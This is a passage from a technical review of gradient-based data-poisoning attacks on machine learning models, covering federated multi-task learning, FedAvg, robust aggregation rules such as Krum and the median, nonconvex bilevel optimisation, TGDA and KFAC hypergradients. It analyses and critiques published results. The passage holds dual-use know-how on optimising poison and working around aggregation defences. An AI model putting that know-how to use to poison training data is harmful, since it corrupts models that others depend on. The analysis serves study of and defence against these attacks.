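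AT2FL also substitutes the latest change $\Delta\hat\alpha$ for the dual variables $\hat\alpha$ in the derivative. Once the clients have solved their training problem exactly, the dual variables stop changing, so AT2FL's gradient is zero even if the attacker could do more damage. Training does not quite reach that point during the attack, because the poison keeps changing and the clients have to keep adjusting to it. Sun and colleagues used a step size of 100 and found that the damage grew with the step size and then levelled off, as one would expect if large steps quickly bring the poison to the limit on its length.

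The factor $\Omega(t,s)$ is harder to explain, because by the formula for $w_t$ it should be $K(t,s)$, which comes from an inverse. *Distributed Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (2016) derives the same relationship for the penalty $\mathrm{tr}(W\Omega W^\top)$ alone, and there too the models depend on $\Omega^{-1}$. Using $\Omega(t,s)$ instead of $K(t,s)$ can reverse the sign. For example, if two related clients have 1 on the diagonal of $\Omega$ and −0.5 off it, and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the off-diagonal entry of $K$ is +0.133. An indirect attack that used $\Omega(t,s)$ would therefore move the poison in the direction that helps the target.

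Sun and colleagues may have meant $\Omega$ to be the covariance between tasks, as in *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (2012), where related tasks have positive entries and the penalty contains $\Omega^{-1}$. They call their estimated $\Omega$ a correlation matrix, which fits this reading. For two clients, the factor would then have the right sign but the wrong size. Their formula for the hinge loss, which they use for classification, also has a sign problem. It gives the slope as $y_t^j x_t^j$, but the slope is actually $-y_t^j x_t^j$ for examples inside the margin and zero for the rest. Since the attacks worked, their code may differ from the printed formulas.

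Finally, AT2FL treats $\Omega$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, although the server re-estimates $\Omega$ in every iteration. If a poisoned client's model drifts away from the others, the server may treat that client as unrelated to them. This would weaken the link that an indirect attack depends on, and the attacker would find out only afterward.

### Most of the damage stayed where the poison was

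Sun and colleagues tested the attack on five prediction tasks: spotting lesions in endoscopy images from 6 clinics (EndAD), recognising when 30 phone users were sitting (Human Activity), detecting landmines by radar in 29 regions, and predicting two symptom scores for 42 Parkinson's patients. They randomly chose half of the clients as targets, poisoned an equal number of clients, and gave each poisoned client extra data equal to 20 per cent of its clean data. The random baselines inject randomly chosen examples instead of optimised ones. The table shows the average error over 10 runs, as a percentage for the first three tasks and as root mean squared error for the two Parkinson's scores.

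| Task | No attack | Random direct | Direct | Random indirect | Indirect | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 6.9 | 7.7 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Human Activity | 2.6 | 3.3 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 17.8 |
| Landmine | 5.7 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Parkinson's, total | 6.3 | 13.7 | 44.9 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 22.0 |
| Parkinson's, motor | 4.1 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

Optimising the poisoned examples matters in a direct attack. On the Human Activity dataset, random examples increased error by 0.7 percentage points, while optimised ones increased it by 26.8. But a direct attack barely depends on the federation, because the attacker already controls data at every client it wants to harm.

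Indirect attacks, which exploit the links between clients, raised error much less. On EndAD, error rose from 6.9 to 7.3 per cent, an increase smaller than the reported spread across runs. The hybrid results are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues chose the poisoned clients for that attack at random from all clients, so on average it reached about half of the targets directly. The resulting increase in the targets' error was 41 to 57 per cent of the increase from the direct attack, which is roughly what one would expect if poison harmed only the clients that held it.

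Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to $\Omega$. Targets and poisoned clients were strongly correlated on Landmine, where the indirect attack raised error by 1.7 points and random indirect poison had almost no effect. On EndAD, correlations were low and each clinic could learn a good classifier alone. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing $\Omega$ with the data held fixed. It also fits the Parkinson's data less well, because the indirect attack raised the motor error by two thirds even though correlations were weak.

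Every model in these experiments is linear. EndAD involves images, but a pretrained network first turns each one into 128 fixed features. Sun and colleagues did not test any robust aggregation. Their attacker controls half the clients and computes the gradient from the targets' own data. Shejwalkar and colleagues left AT2FL out of their comparison of attacks because its clients learn different tasks instead of one shared model.

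### Following the poison through many rounds

In federated averaging (FedAvg), which combines a shared model with plain averaging, the derivative of the final model is found by applying the chain rule round by round.

Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, did this for a related question, namely how the shared model would change if one client had never taken part. The same steps work for a change in a client's data. Let $D_t = dw^t/dx$ be the response of the shared model after round $t$, and let $p_k$ be client $k$'s share of the average. Then

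$$D_t = \Big[\sum_{k} p_k\prod_{i}\big(I - \eta H_{t,i}^k\big)\Big]D_{t-1} + p_a B_t,$$

where the sum runs over the clients in that round, the product runs over each client's local steps, $\eta$ is their step size, and $H_{t,i}^k$ is the Hessian of client $k$'s loss at its $i$-th step. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier rounds. The second is new influence, and it is present only if the server picks the attacker's client $a$. $B_t$ is the direct effect of the poison on that client's local training.

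In the earlier example with one parameter, where the learner's gradient is $1.1w - 0.1x$ and the step size is 0.5, the bracket is 0.45 and the new influence is 0.05 per round. The response after each of the first three rounds is 0.050, 0.0725 and 0.083, approaching the 0.0909 that implicit differentiation gives. If the poisoned client misses the second round, honest training halves the response to 0.025. The poison's effect therefore fades in rounds the client misses, and an attacker cannot know in advance which rounds its clients will join.

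The formula also assumes that small changes stay small. Xue and colleagues bounded the error of their estimate and found that it levels off for a strongly convex loss with a small enough step size, but can grow exponentially with the number of rounds for a nonconvex one. Dropping the carried-over term removes the exponential growth, but the estimate is then zero for every client absent from the latest round, which is 95 of 100 clients when 5 take part in each round. As a compromise, they keep the term for some layers of a network and drop it for others. In their hardest setting, the estimated and true influence on the loss had a correlation of 0.62.

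When client data are non-IID, FedAvg may not converge to a stationary point of the combined training loss. Suppose an honest client has the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ and the attacker's client has the more sharply curved loss $2(w-x)^2$. Training on the pooled data would give $w = 0.8x$. If each client instead trains to completion before the server averages, the honest client returns 0, the attacker's client returns $x$, and the average is $0.5x$. With five local steps of size 0.1, repeated rounds settle at about $0.69x$. Implicit differentiation of the pooled loss gives $dw/dx = 0.8$ regardless of the number of local steps, which is correct only when clients take one step per round.

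The correct condition for an end point is that another full round would leave the model unchanged. Writing one round as $w \mapsto F(w,x)$, the response is

$$\frac{dw^*}{dx} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

This gives 0.5 and 0.69 in the two cases above. But it requires differentiating through every client's local training, and with random client selection the model may never settle at a fixed point.

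### What the attacker cannot see

The matrices in both formulas depend on honest clients' data. *FedNest* (2022), a method for solving bilevel problems in federated systems, identifies this as a central difficulty even when all participants cooperate, because the hypergradient depends nonlinearly on the global Hessian, which no client has. *FedNest* gets around this by having sampled clients contribute to the calculation step by step, but an attacker cannot ask honest clients to do the same.

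The attacker can use its own data as a substitute, but this works poorly when data are non-IID. In the example with two clients, an attacker that assumed every client had the same curvature as its own would predict a response of 1, when the true response is between 0.5 and 0.8. The predicted sign is still correct because the example has only one parameter. With many parameters, the inverse Hessian also rotates the gradient, so using the wrong curvature can make the predicted direction wrong.

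In practice, what an attacker can know depends on how much of the system it has compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that someone who can only plant data on a device sees neither the shared model nor its predictions, because the model in training is separate from the one the device uses. Such an attacker has to choose the poisoned data before training starts. It can train a stand-in model on the data it has, but they found that the attack was weaker when the stand-in's architecture differed from the real model's.

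*Towards Poisoning of Federated Support Vector Machines with Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2023) tested gradient-based poisoning under this kind of restriction. Each attacker saw only its own device's data and did not cooperate with the others. It split these data into a training half and a validation half, then used Biggio and colleagues' method to find poison that would damage a support vector machine trained on that device alone. The attacker never differentiated through the server's calculation and only hoped that a bad local model would make the shared model worse.

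Mouri and colleagues tested an attack on 15 devices, each holding 100 images, using two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One adversarial device could lower accuracy by 2 per cent, and a third of the devices could lower it by up to 30 per cent. The attack did more damage when the adversarial devices trained only on poisoned data. These results suggest that local information is enough for a damaging attack when attackers are numerous. However, the devices were few, each trained once before the server combined the results, and a third is a very large share of clients to control.

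### Aggregation rules that block the derivative

An average gives every update a fixed weight, so its derivative with respect to an update is that weight. With robust rules, the derivative can depend on the values sent, as an example with one coordinate shows. Suppose four honest clients send the values 1, 2, 2.8 and 4, and a malicious client sends either 10 or 2.4. The table gives the server's result and, in brackets, its derivative with respect to the malicious value. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end, and the norm bound is 5. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, using the two nearest in this example.

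| Rule | Malicious value 10 | Malicious value 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.96 (0.2) | 2.44 (0.2) |
| Norm bounding | 2.96 (0) | 2.44 (0.2) |
| Trimmed mean | 2.93 (0) | 2.40 (0.33) |
| Median | 2.80 (0) | 2.40 (1) |
| Krum | 2.00 (0) | 2.40 (1) |

For every rule here except the average, the derivative of the result with respect to the malicious client's update is zero when that update is 10. The median stays at 2.8 whether the client sends 10, 11 or 1,000, Krum does not select the value, and the trimmed mean discards it. By the chain rule, the derivative of the result with respect to the poison is this derivative times the derivative of the update with respect to the poison. It is therefore also zero, so gradient ascent cannot show the attacker how to change the poison.

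A zero derivative means only that small changes to the malicious client's value have no effect. The client can still gain influence by moving its value in among the honest ones. The median and Krum then give it full control of that coordinate, which is five times the influence it has over the average, but only while its value stays between those of its neighbours.

The derivative does not exist at the points where the outcome switches. The median has a corner where the malicious value passes an honest one, and Krum's output can jump. For example, when the malicious value falls from 4.5 to 4.4, Krum's choice changes from one honest update, 2, to another, 4. In a real model Krum chooses a whole vector, so a tiny change in one client's data can replace every coordinate at once. An attacker who does not see the other updates also cannot tell which side of a switch it is on.

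Norm bounding removes less of the attacker's gradient than the one-coordinate example suggests. It scales an update longer than the threshold down to the threshold without changing its direction. With many parameters, the derivative is therefore zero only along the update itself, so an attacker can still use a gradient to change the update's direction.

For the other rules, attackers often use a search instead of a gradient. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for instance, flipped labels on poisoned clients, tried different amounts of flipped data, and kept the most damaging amount. This search requires no derivative of the aggregation rule. They varied the amount because Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, accepted most poisoned updates when they came from about 10 examples but rejected most of them once the poisoned set was slightly larger than an average honest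 client's data (about 24 examples).

Many systems still have no robust aggregation rule for an attacker to get past. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. All of them offered federated averaging, but only three (from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project) listed a robust aggregation rule.

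### Tests under realistic conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that earlier work had exaggerated the threat by assuming that attackers controlled 20 to 50 per cent of clients. They simulated large systems, with 34,000 clients for FEMNIST (handwritten characters), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records). When the server used plain averaging and 0.1 per cent of clients sent updates computed from poisoned data, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent on FEMNIST, from 86.6 to 85.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 85.3 on Purchase. Elsewhere in the paper they give the FEMNIST loss as about 5 points, which is inconsistent with these figures. Model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of clients lowered accuracy to 73.4, 82.9 and 76.4 per cent respectively.

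With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these scales lowered accuracy by more than 1 point. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well. With up to 1 per cent of clients compromised, data poisoning had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even under plain averaging and even when each poisoned client held 1,000 times as much data as an average honest one.

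They credit client sampling for this robustness. With 34 malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 picked per round, about 95 per cent of rounds contain no malicious client, and updates from honest clients have time to undo the damage. But the small share of malicious clients seems to matter more than sampling itself. When they varied the number of clients per round, the effect of data poisoning hardly changed, because the expected share of poisoned updates stayed the same.

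These results provide little evidence about optimised poison, however, because the data poisoning attacks were all forms of label flipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded back-gradient poisoning, which computes the hypergradient by going back through the training steps, because it took about 10 days for part of MNIST and was still ineffective. This is a good reason to doubt that such attacks were practical at the time, but it doesn't show how much damage a faster and more accurate gradient computation could do.

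Zhang and colleagues compared more methods in a less realistic setting. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round. The next table shows how often attacks on MNIST produced the attacker's chosen label when clients sent one gradient per round. The figures average seven attacks that poison data, some of which also manipulate the update.

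| Aggregation rule | Attack success, IID data (%) | Attack success, non-IID data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Norm bounding | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 74.7 | 58.4 |
| Median | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| Krum | 11.7 | 39.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 11.8 | 44.4 |
| FLTrust | 20.1 | 20.4 |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most attacks when honest clients had similar data, but let through more than three times as many when their data differed. This fits the one-coordinate example, where greater differences among honest updates make a poisoned one harder to detect. FLTrust was unaffected. It compares each update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset, so it depends less on honest updates being similar.

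Norm bounding was enough against untargeted attacks in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations, but it had no effect in this study. The two studies measure different things, because most of these seven attacks plant a backdoor, which doesn't need a large update. None of the 15 attacks computes a hypergradient, and the simple ones did best. BadNets, which only adds a trigger to some images and changes their labels, succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences and settings, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 69.7 per cent.

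Chen and colleagues reintroduced random client selection in simulations of federated averaging with no defence. The server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, and between 1 and 10 of the 100 are malicious. They point out that earlier attacks assumed a lot about how many malicious clients take part in a round. To have at least four in a round with 99 per cent probability, they calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients, or 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice. With 10 malicious clients, four or more appear together in fewer than 1 per cent of rounds.

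Another of their calculations understates the attacker's chances. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001 per cent, which is correct for one particular client. But an attacker with 10 clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, and the chance of that is about 13 per cent for any given five rounds.

Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks, first with IID data and identical, reliable devices, and then with non-IID data, slower devices and failed connections. They measured average success over the last tenth of training. Several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets in the first setting, but results in the second depended heavily on the dataset. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, but only one of the four tested on Texas100, a set of hospital records, remained consistently effective. On Purchase100,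 an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, which would reveal the attack. Adding more malicious clients did not reliably make attacks stronger.

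## What happens when the model's training loss is nonconvex?

Biggio and colleagues, Koh and Liang, and Grazzi and colleagues all attacked models with a convex training loss, where every local minimum is also a global one. A neural network's nonconvex training loss has many minima of different depths, flat directions, and regions where it curves downwards. An attacker can still evaluate the hypergradient formula for such a loss, but the result may not predict the effect of retraining.

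### Minima that disappear

One parameter is again enough to show the problem. Suppose the learner minimises

$$\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2 - xw,$$

where $x$ is the poison. At $x=0$ this loss has two equally good minima, at $w=-1$ and $w=1$, and a hump between them at $w=0$. Lowering $x$ makes the left-hand minimum deeper and the right-hand one shallower. The gradient is zero where $w^3-w=x$, the curvature is $3w^2-1$, and the mixed derivative is −1, so implicit differentiation gives the response

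$$\frac{dw^*}{dx}=\frac{1}{3w^2-1}.$$

Suppose training has reached the right-hand minimum, and the attacker wants the target client's loss, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, to be high. The attacker lowers $x$ in small steps, and the learner continues training the same model after each step.

| Poison $x$ | Trained model $w$ | Curvature | Response | Target client's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
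| −0.2 | 0.879 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
| −0.3 | 0.786 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.023 |
| −0.38 | 0.630 | 0.19 | 5.27 | 0.069 |
| −0.39 | −1.156 | 3.01 | 0.33 | 2.325 |

At $x\approx-0.385$ the right-hand minimum merges with the hump and disappears, and the model slides to the only minimum left. The hypergradient at $x=-0.38$ is −1.95, which implies that lowering $x$ by another 0.01 would raise the target's loss by about 0.02, but the loss actually rises by 2.26. At $x=0$ the hypergradient is zero because the model already fits the target client perfectly. An attacker who followed the hypergradient from there would never move, although a far more damaging value of $x$ is only 0.39 away.

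Minima can vanish with other formulas too. In *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a smooth loss that has two minima at one value of the leader's variable and a single minimum at another. Between those values, a stationary point must lose its curvature, and they prove that no sufficiently small change to the loss can prevent this.

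*Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the Hessian is invertible at every stationary point for every value of $x$. Under that assumption (and mild technical ones), the local minima form a fixed number of smooth branches that never meet, and implicit differentiation works along each branch. The example above violates the assumption at $x\approx\pm0.385$, so this result does not cover it. The example also violates the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which every stationary point would be a global minimum. Jiang and colleagues show that, for typical smooth losses, the Hessians at stationary points are invertible for almost every $x$. The derivative therefore exists nearly everywhere, but an attacker taking steps of finite size can cross the exceptional values without noticing.

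In a second example from Jiang and colleagues, the follower's solution jumps without the warning that falling curvature would give. The follower's loss is $(w-x)^4-2(w-x)^2$, which has minima at $x-1$ and $x+1$, and the curvature at both is always 8. Suppose the follower always starts gradient descent at $w=0$. If $x$ is slightly negative, it ends near 1, and if $x$ is slightly positive, it ends near −1. Both minima still exist, but the local maximum between them, at $w=x$, has moved from one side of the starting point to the other.

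The leader's loss can jump even when the follower's loss is convex. In an example from *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023), the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $xy$, which is linear in $y$, and the leader's loss is $x^2+y^2$. As $x$ rises through 0, the follower switches from 1 to 0 and the leader's loss drops from 1 to 0. Such jumps did not occur in the convex attacks where a squared penalty gave the training loss positive curvature in every direction.

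### Flat directions

Large networks usually have more parameters than necessary to fit their data. Many parameter settings then achieve the same lowest loss, and the Hessian is singular. Suppose a model's predictions on the training data depend only on the sum of two parameters, and the learner minimises $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-x)^2$. If $x$ rises by 1, the sum must rise by 1, but the optimality condition does not determine how to split the increase between the two parameters. If predictions on the validation data depend on $w_1$ alone, the attacker's gradient depends on how much of the increase goes to $w_1$.

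The training algorithm determines how the parameters respond. Plain gradient descent always changes these two parameters by equal amounts, so each rises by a half. This is also the smallest response that satisfies the optimality condition. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) use the smallest response as their standard definition of the derivative when the Hessian is singular. They point out that a truncated Neumann series gives roughly the same result as damping, which means adding a small positive constant to the curvature in every direction before inverting the Hessian. Damping guarantees that an answer exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer matches how a particular network's parameters change when it is retrained. Different approximations can also lead the leader to very different solutions.

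One response is to make the choice of solution part of the problem. *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (Arbel and Mairal, 2022) introduces a rule that picks one of the follower's stationary points for each choice by the leader, and extends implicit differentiation to some cases where the Hessian is singular. Jiang and colleagues define the follower as an algorithm with a given starting point and step size, instead of an ideal player who always finds the global minimum. This describes a real learner better, but the leader's objective still has jumps. They smooth it by averaging over random changes to $x$, and estimate the gradient of the average by solving the follower's problem at each sampled value. Their bound on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to the number of variables the leader controls, so the method is unpromising for an attacker choosing a million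 pixel values.

### Warm and cold starts

If the outcome depends on where training starts, an attacker has to decide where its simulated learner should start. Vicol and colleagues distinguish two practices. In a cold start, the attacker resets the model to the same initial parameters after every change to the poison and retrains it. In a warm start, the attacker continues training from the current parameters, which takes much less computation because a small change to the poison usually requires only a little more training.

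The same poison can have different effects on a learner that restarts from a fixed point and one that is warm-started. In the example with the disappearing minimum, a learner that always starts at $w=0.5$ and takes small steps switches to the left-hand minimum when $x$ falls to $-0.375$. A warm-started learner switches at $-0.385$, and if the attacker then raises $x$ again, it stays on the left until $x$ reaches $+0.385$. Between $-0.385$ and $+0.385$, the warm-started model depends on the poison's history as well as its current value.

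Vicol and colleagues found that a warm-started model can absorb a lot of information about the leader's objective, even when the leader controls only a few numbers. In one example, the leader controls just two training points, and a model that keeps training as those points move can come to fit a much larger dataset. A poisoning attack may therefore look more damaging while it is running than it turns out to be when a victim trains a new model on the final poison. Federated learning is closer to a warm start, since each round begins from the previous shared model.

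### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues applied implicit differentiation to neural networks despite these difficulties. Their attack uses an algorithm from the 1970s called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which alternates two updates:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,D_x\ell(x_t,w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\beta\,\nabla_w f(x_t,w_t).$$

The learner takes an ordinary training step of size $\beta$. The attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$ along the hypergradient, using conjugate gradient to solve the linear system.

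Earlier attacks optimised poison points one at a time, so their running time grew with the number of points. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, the generator, which takes ordinary training images with their labels and outputs altered images. The attacker adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$, and the same hypergradient formula applies with $\theta$ in place of $x$. Each update to $\theta$ changes every poison point at once, and the labels stay correct.

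Before the attack, they trained the generator to reproduce its input, so that the first poison images looked like clean ones. This step increased the drop in MNIST accuracy from between 0.26 and 0.57 percentage points to between 1.11 and 2.79, depending on the model. They conclude that poison needs to resemble clean data. Another possible explanation is that the attacker's problem is also nonconvex, and an untrained generator is a poor starting point for optimizing it.

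### The gradient at a half-trained model

TGDA evaluates the hypergradient at the current model $w_t$, although the derivation assumes that training has finished. If the training gradient at $w_t$ is a nonzero vector $r$, then $w_t$ is a stationary point of the modified loss $f(x,w)-r^\top w$. The formula describes how that point moves as $x$ changes and $r$ stays fixed, as if the learner always stopped with the same gradient left over. It approaches the true response only as $r$ approaches zero and the model approaches a minimum.

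With a convex loss this matters little. In the earlier quadratic example, stopping after one round gave a response with the right sign and an error of 10 per cent. In the nonconvex example at $x=-0.3$, the true response is 1.17. For a model still moving toward the right-hand minimum, the computed response is −4 at $w=0.5$, where the curvature is negative, and 12.5 at $w=0.6$, where the curvature is barely positive. An attacker who used −4 would move the poison in the wrong direction. Negative curvature also makes conjugate gradient unreliable, because the quadratic it is meant to minimise then has no minimum.

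The situation improves once the model is close to a minimum with positive curvature. For a related method that differentiates through $k$ training steps, Bolte and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^k$ for some $\rho$ below 1, so alternating between the players amounts to gradient descent with a small bias. But $\rho$ approaches 1 as the curvature approaches zero. With a step size of 0.1, reducing the model's distance from the right-hand minimum a hundredfold takes about 21 steps at $x=0$ and about 240 at $x=-0.38$, and an attacker does not know in advance which case applies.

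Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from a fully trained model and giving the learner 20 steps for each attacker step. That keeps the model near a minimum if the poison changes slowly. They do not report how far the model was from convergence when they computed the gradients, so the experiments test whether the poison works, not whether the gradients were correct.

### Results with 3 per cent poison

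After each attack, Lu and colleagues trained a new model on the clean and poisoned data together and measured its accuracy on test images, which is a fair check on the problem with warm starts. Their baselines included label flipping, which involves no optimisation, and two methods that differentiate through training steps: back-gradient poisoning on MNIST and MetaPoison on CIFAR-10. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with running time in hours in brackets. ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with 18 layers.

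| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flipping | Back-gradient or MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) |
| MNIST, small network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 1.13 (35) | 4.29 (42) |
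| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 2.05 (108) | 5.54 (162) |

TGDA does little more damage than the baselines when the training loss is convex. On logistic regression, the back-gradient attack came close, and another baseline took 19 hours to match TGDA's 2.79-point drop in accuracy. On the neural networks, TGDA did at least two and a half times as much damage as any baseline. The drops in accuracy were small in absolute terms but large relative to the models' original error rates. The error rate of the convolutional network on MNIST rose from 0.87 to 1.98 per cent, and that of ResNet-18 rose from 5.05 to 10.59 per cent.

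It is less clear how much of this is due to the hypergradient. The back-gradient attack built its poison one point at a time and had no generator, and MetaPoison was designed to make a model misclassify particular images, not to lower its overall accuracy. The comparison also changes several things at once, including the number of training steps. A zero-sum version of TGDA had almost no effect, which is the best evidence that the choice of objective and gradient matters.

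The optimisation also seems to have fallen short of the best attack. Poison that Lu and colleagues made against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 from poison made against logistic regression itself. Poison made against logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points, so an attacker who guesses the victim's model wrongly can lose most of the effect.

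All of these tests were centralised, with one learner holding all the data and no clients, rounds or aggregation rules. The attacker had all the clean training data, unlike a malicious client, and knew the model and the training procedure. Even in this setting, the attack required substantial computing resources. For ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues had to split the dataset into eight parts and attack each on a separate graphics processor.

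### Three tests of how to solve the nested problem

The first test reversed the order of play so that the defender moved first. Damage fell for all three MNIST models, most for the convolutional network. This result is hard to interpret because, once the model is fixed, the validation loss does not depend on the poison, so an attacker who moves second has nothing to optimise in the game as written. Since the reversed attack still did damage, the attacker must have used some other gradient in the implementation, which Lu and colleagues do not specify. The result is consistent with the idea that an attacker gains by anticipating retraining, but the test does not isolate the value of moving first.

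The second test varied how many steps each player took before the other moved. The last two columns show the drop in MNIST accuracy in percentage points.

| Attacker steps | Learner steps | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

If the learner never trains during the attack, the attack fails. The attacker then computes every gradient on the clean model, which already has a low validation loss, so $\nabla_w\ell$ is probably close to zero, as it was at $x=0$ in the one-parameter example. Even one learner step per attacker step gives the attack most of the improvement that comes from training the learner.

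When the attacker took one step per cycle, more learner steps made the attack stronger, in line with Grazzi and colleagues' results for a convex model. When the attacker took 20, more learner steps made the attack weaker. Lu and colleagues attribute the strength of the attack with 20 attacker steps and one learner step to a better solution of the attacker's problem. However, the setting with 20 steps each gave the attacker as many steps per cycle and did less damage than one attacker step with 20 learner steps. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since they are larger than the spread reported across repeated runs of the standard setting (0.07 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the small network). Lu and colleagues used 20 learner steps per attacker step by default because developers generally train a model to convergence before deploying it. Taking 20 attacker steps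 per learner step needed ten times as much computation as this default, because each attacker step requires solving a linear system, while a learner step requires only an ordinary gradient.

In the third test, warm starts did more damage than cold starts. They lowered accuracy by 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points on the three MNIST models, while cold starts lowered it by 2.41, 1.27 and 0.80. The final evaluation trains a new model from scratch, which might seem to favor cold starts, but the cold start in this test was unusual. According to the paper's formula, the learner returned at every step to the model pretrained on clean data and moved one step away from it, so it never got far enough to show where full retraining on the poison would lead. The test is good evidence against stopping so close to the clean model, but it provides little evidence about cold starts that run to convergence, which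 would take far more computation.

### A cheaper approximation to the curvature

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* repeated the poisoning experiment in 2026 with a different way of handling the Hessian. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) treats each layer of a network separately. For a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix, it approximates the layer's curvature by a Kronecker product $B\otimes A$, a large matrix made up of every product of an entry of $B$ and an entry of $A$. Here $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ over the data, and $B$ is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. To multiply a vector by the inverse, one arranges the vector as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the weights and computes

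$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. $A$ and $B$ have a million entries each, which makes them small enough to invert directly instead of running many iterations of conjugate gradient.

KFAC also changes which curvature the attacker uses. It approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own nonlinearity and can be negative. The remaining curvature is never negative, and damping makes the matrix invertible. In the one-parameter example, the Gauss-Newton curvature is $2w^2$ instead of $3w^2-1$. For the half-trained model at $w=0.5$ and $x=-0.3$, this gives a response of 2, compared with −4 from the exact Hessian and a true value of 1.17. However, it underestimates the response near a jump, giving 1.26 instead of 5.27 at $x=-0.38$.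 Gauss-Newton curvature makes the gradient steadier but does not restore the guarantees of a convex loss.

In the new experiments, the poison was again 3 per cent of the training set. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, with hours in brackets.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | TGDA with the Hessian | TGDA with KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.34 | 2.78 (0.7) | 5.40 (0.4) |
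| MNIST, small network | 98.02 | 1.48 (7.3) | 3.99 (3.2) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 64.30 | 2.04 (21.5) | 3.44 (6.2) |

KFAC did more damage in every case and took about 30 to 60 per cent of the time. On the small network, it tripled the error rate. BOME, which uses only first derivatives, was about as fast as KFAC but lowered accuracy by only 1.63 to 2.22 points.

Better handling of nonconvexity cannot fully explain the increase in damage, because damage also nearly doubled for logistic regression, which is convex. Conjugate gradient may have stopped too early to be accurate. KFAC may also have produced longer gradients, and so larger attacker steps at the same nominal step size. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* does not measure the accuracy of the gradients in this task, so its results cannot separate these two explanations. Lu and colleagues had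 already reported a larger fall on CIFAR-10, of 4.29 points, using the older method on a network of the same general design whose clean accuracy was about 5 points higher. The MNIST comparison is more reliable because its baselines closely match the original figures.

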